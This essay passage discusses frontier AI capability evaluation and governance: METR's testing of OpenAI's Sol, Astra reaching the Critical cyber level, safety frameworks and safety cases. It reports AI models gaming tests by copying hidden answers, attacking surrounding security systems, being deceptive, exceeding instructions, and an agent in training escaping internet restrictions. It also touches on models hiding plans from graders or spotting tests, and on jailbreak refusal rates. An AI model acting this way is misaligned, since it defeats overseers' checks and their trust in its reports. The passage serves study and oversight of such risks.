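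Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts removes most of the evidence about the longest tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success overestimates the model's ability to write software, since it can copy a hidden answer without being able to work it out. Finding the answer still takes skill, so someone who wants to know whether Sol can gain unauthorized access might reasonably count the same attempt as a success.

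METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because neither the other test scores OpenAI had supplied nor the long-term trend in AI ability suggested that Sol was far ahead of other models. This is a reasonable inference, but it relies more on the company's information than METR's earlier judgements did. When METR tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its own estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, and even the top of the range was under 6 hours. That range gave a useful upper limit on the model's ability, which the measurements of Sol did not provide.

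### Levels that nobody can rule out

If a company waits for proof that its system has a dangerous ability, that proof may come when an attacker uses the ability. The company can avoid this by taking precautions as soon as it can no longer show that the system lacks the ability. Anyone who wants to relax the precautions then has to provide evidence that the ability is absent, which reverses the practical burden of proof.

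OpenAI followed this rule with Astra. The company's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

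On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had not finished testing, but it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. By then Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, the testers built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate assessment led by experts, it escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It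 also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

These successes are much stronger evidence than the August statement, because a model that has found and exploited an unknown flaw can clearly do so. They don't quite establish the whole definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels". OpenAI's published examples cover a browser and an operating system. Extending the result to power stations or hospital networks is a judgement, though it seems a fair one for a model that succeeded against two of the most heavily defended kinds of software.

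Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost every model, since no test is perfect. The rule needs a cutoff, which should depend on what each mistake would cost, as with the city council's manual controls. Let M be the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, F the cost of treating a safe model as dangerous, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Treating it as dangerous has the lower expected cost if

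p > F/(F + M).

If missing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 5%. The model that failed the test at the start of this section, with a 15% chance of being capable, would then need the stricter safeguards. If a miss would be only 4 times as bad, the cutoff is 20% and the company could treat the model as safe. OpenAI's August announcement did not include a cutoff, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt it took to trigger the rule.

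False alarms disrupt research and raise computing costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the precautions OpenAI took before anyone had confirmed that Astra was Critical. Many research projects stopped until engineers could move them to safer systems, and monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Staff had to pause any activity that set off a serious alert if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These measures were also partly a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

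Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Restrictions can even increase the danger they are meant to reduce. For example, a hospital's security team that can't use Astra may leave open a flaw that the model would have found. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

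### Who decides

A company that classifies its own model may rate it too low so that it can release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions, or too high to show customers and investors how powerful the model is. OpenAI's statement that Astra is Critical is therefore somewhat less convincing than a confession, which people tend to believe because it hurts the person making it. The working attacks are better evidence of Astra's capability than OpenAI's willingness to announce them.

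*All the lab's AI safety plans* lists the bodies that review such decisions, none of which is a regulator. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. Google DeepMind has safety councils, and Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The company also writes the definitions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was revising the framework while its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. Much of the framework dates from 2023, so there are good reasons to update it. But a company that can redraw a threshold just as a model reaches it could also avoid crossing one. The revisions would be easier to trust if an outside body had to approve them, or if the company had to report each model's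 results under both the old and new definitions.

Outside testers help, but their independence is limited. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that METR did not change any conclusions at their request. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

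A government could do the testing instead. OpenAI has proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models, which would give the public a more independent account of what those models can do. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would only recommend safeguards and could not approve or block a release.

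*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly uses such frameworks to hold companies to account. This works only if the frameworks commit companies to something an outsider can check. A company can easily satisfy "We will test for dangerous capabilities" with a weak test. A promise to publish how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and how often it succeeded would be harder to evade.

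### Safety cases

A safety case makes the company set out its whole argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

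A developer can use four main kinds of argument. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, the developer can argue that the controls on it are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer may have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned people's trust.

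The inability argument is the simplest, because if it succeeds the developer doesn't need to show anything about the model's motives or the quality of the safeguards. But it depends on the model having failed tests, so it is only as good as the elicitation. Testers can strengthen it by using a task easier than the dangerous one. For example, if a model can't build an attack even when testers tell it where the flaw is, it is unlikely to find a flaw and build an attack by itself. Testers should also give the model the best tools and harness they can, and train it on similar tasks.

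The argument stops working as models improve. Once Astra had scored 100% on a test that used known flaws, nobody could cite failure on that easier task. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra had to rest instead on the company's controls and the model's behaviour. When testers tried to talk the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. At that rate, ten independent attempts would still have a nearly 60% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The case therefore also depends on the classifiers and monitors that are supposed to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

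To test the model's own behaviour, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in which attacking the surrounding security systems was a tempting shortcut. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would also avoid the shortcut. METR raised this concern when it tested Sol. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, and said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less.

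thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its instructions. The tests could evidently still detect some problems, and OpenAI was willing to act on them. But GPT-6 Astra's good results had not carried over to a closely related model, so each new model needs its own case.

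### Before training continues

A safety case written just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That month, an agent in training had got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour emerges as AI becomes more capable.

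The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the proposed measures. Companies should avoid rewarding models for cheating and track whether models can detect that they are being tested. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans. Partly trained versions of the model should try to break out of the training environment so that engineers can close the gaps. Companies should also keep unalterable records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

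thezvi thought the list was good and that carrying it out in full would be a great improvement. He still doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The proposal requires approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, but he would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run doesn't sit at one level of management. He wanted companies to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because an attempt that fails against today's safeguards may succeed when a more capable model makes it.

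He also worries about any method that works by listing risks. An argument can be valid and cover every listed risk, yet miss an important one that isn't on the list. The same limitation comes up in the discussion of *Safety Cases Explained*, an introduction to the subject. Its author recommends well-resourced reviewers with an incentive to look for unusual failures, but accepts that some failures will still be unforeseen. In 1960, for instance, an American early-warning radar reported a missile attack after detecting the rising moon.

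Inability is also harder to argue before training than after it, because the developer can't test the model yet and has to predict how capable it will be. The safety case then contains a forecast like those behind the reach premise. If the developer tests the model at intervals during training, each forecast only has to cover the period until the next test. But if the model can gain a lot of ability between tests, the developer needs a margin large enough to cover the gain.

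OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI then proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Under the proposal, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss discussed earlier, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

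Perplexity is convenient because developers can calculate it throughout training without having a model attempt anything dangerous. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't have reflected the change of harness that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, since the model itself stayed the same. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other tests. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. An independent body could solve that problem by scoring every company's models on the same unpublished text, but it would still have to find out what each model can do with good tools and a determined user.
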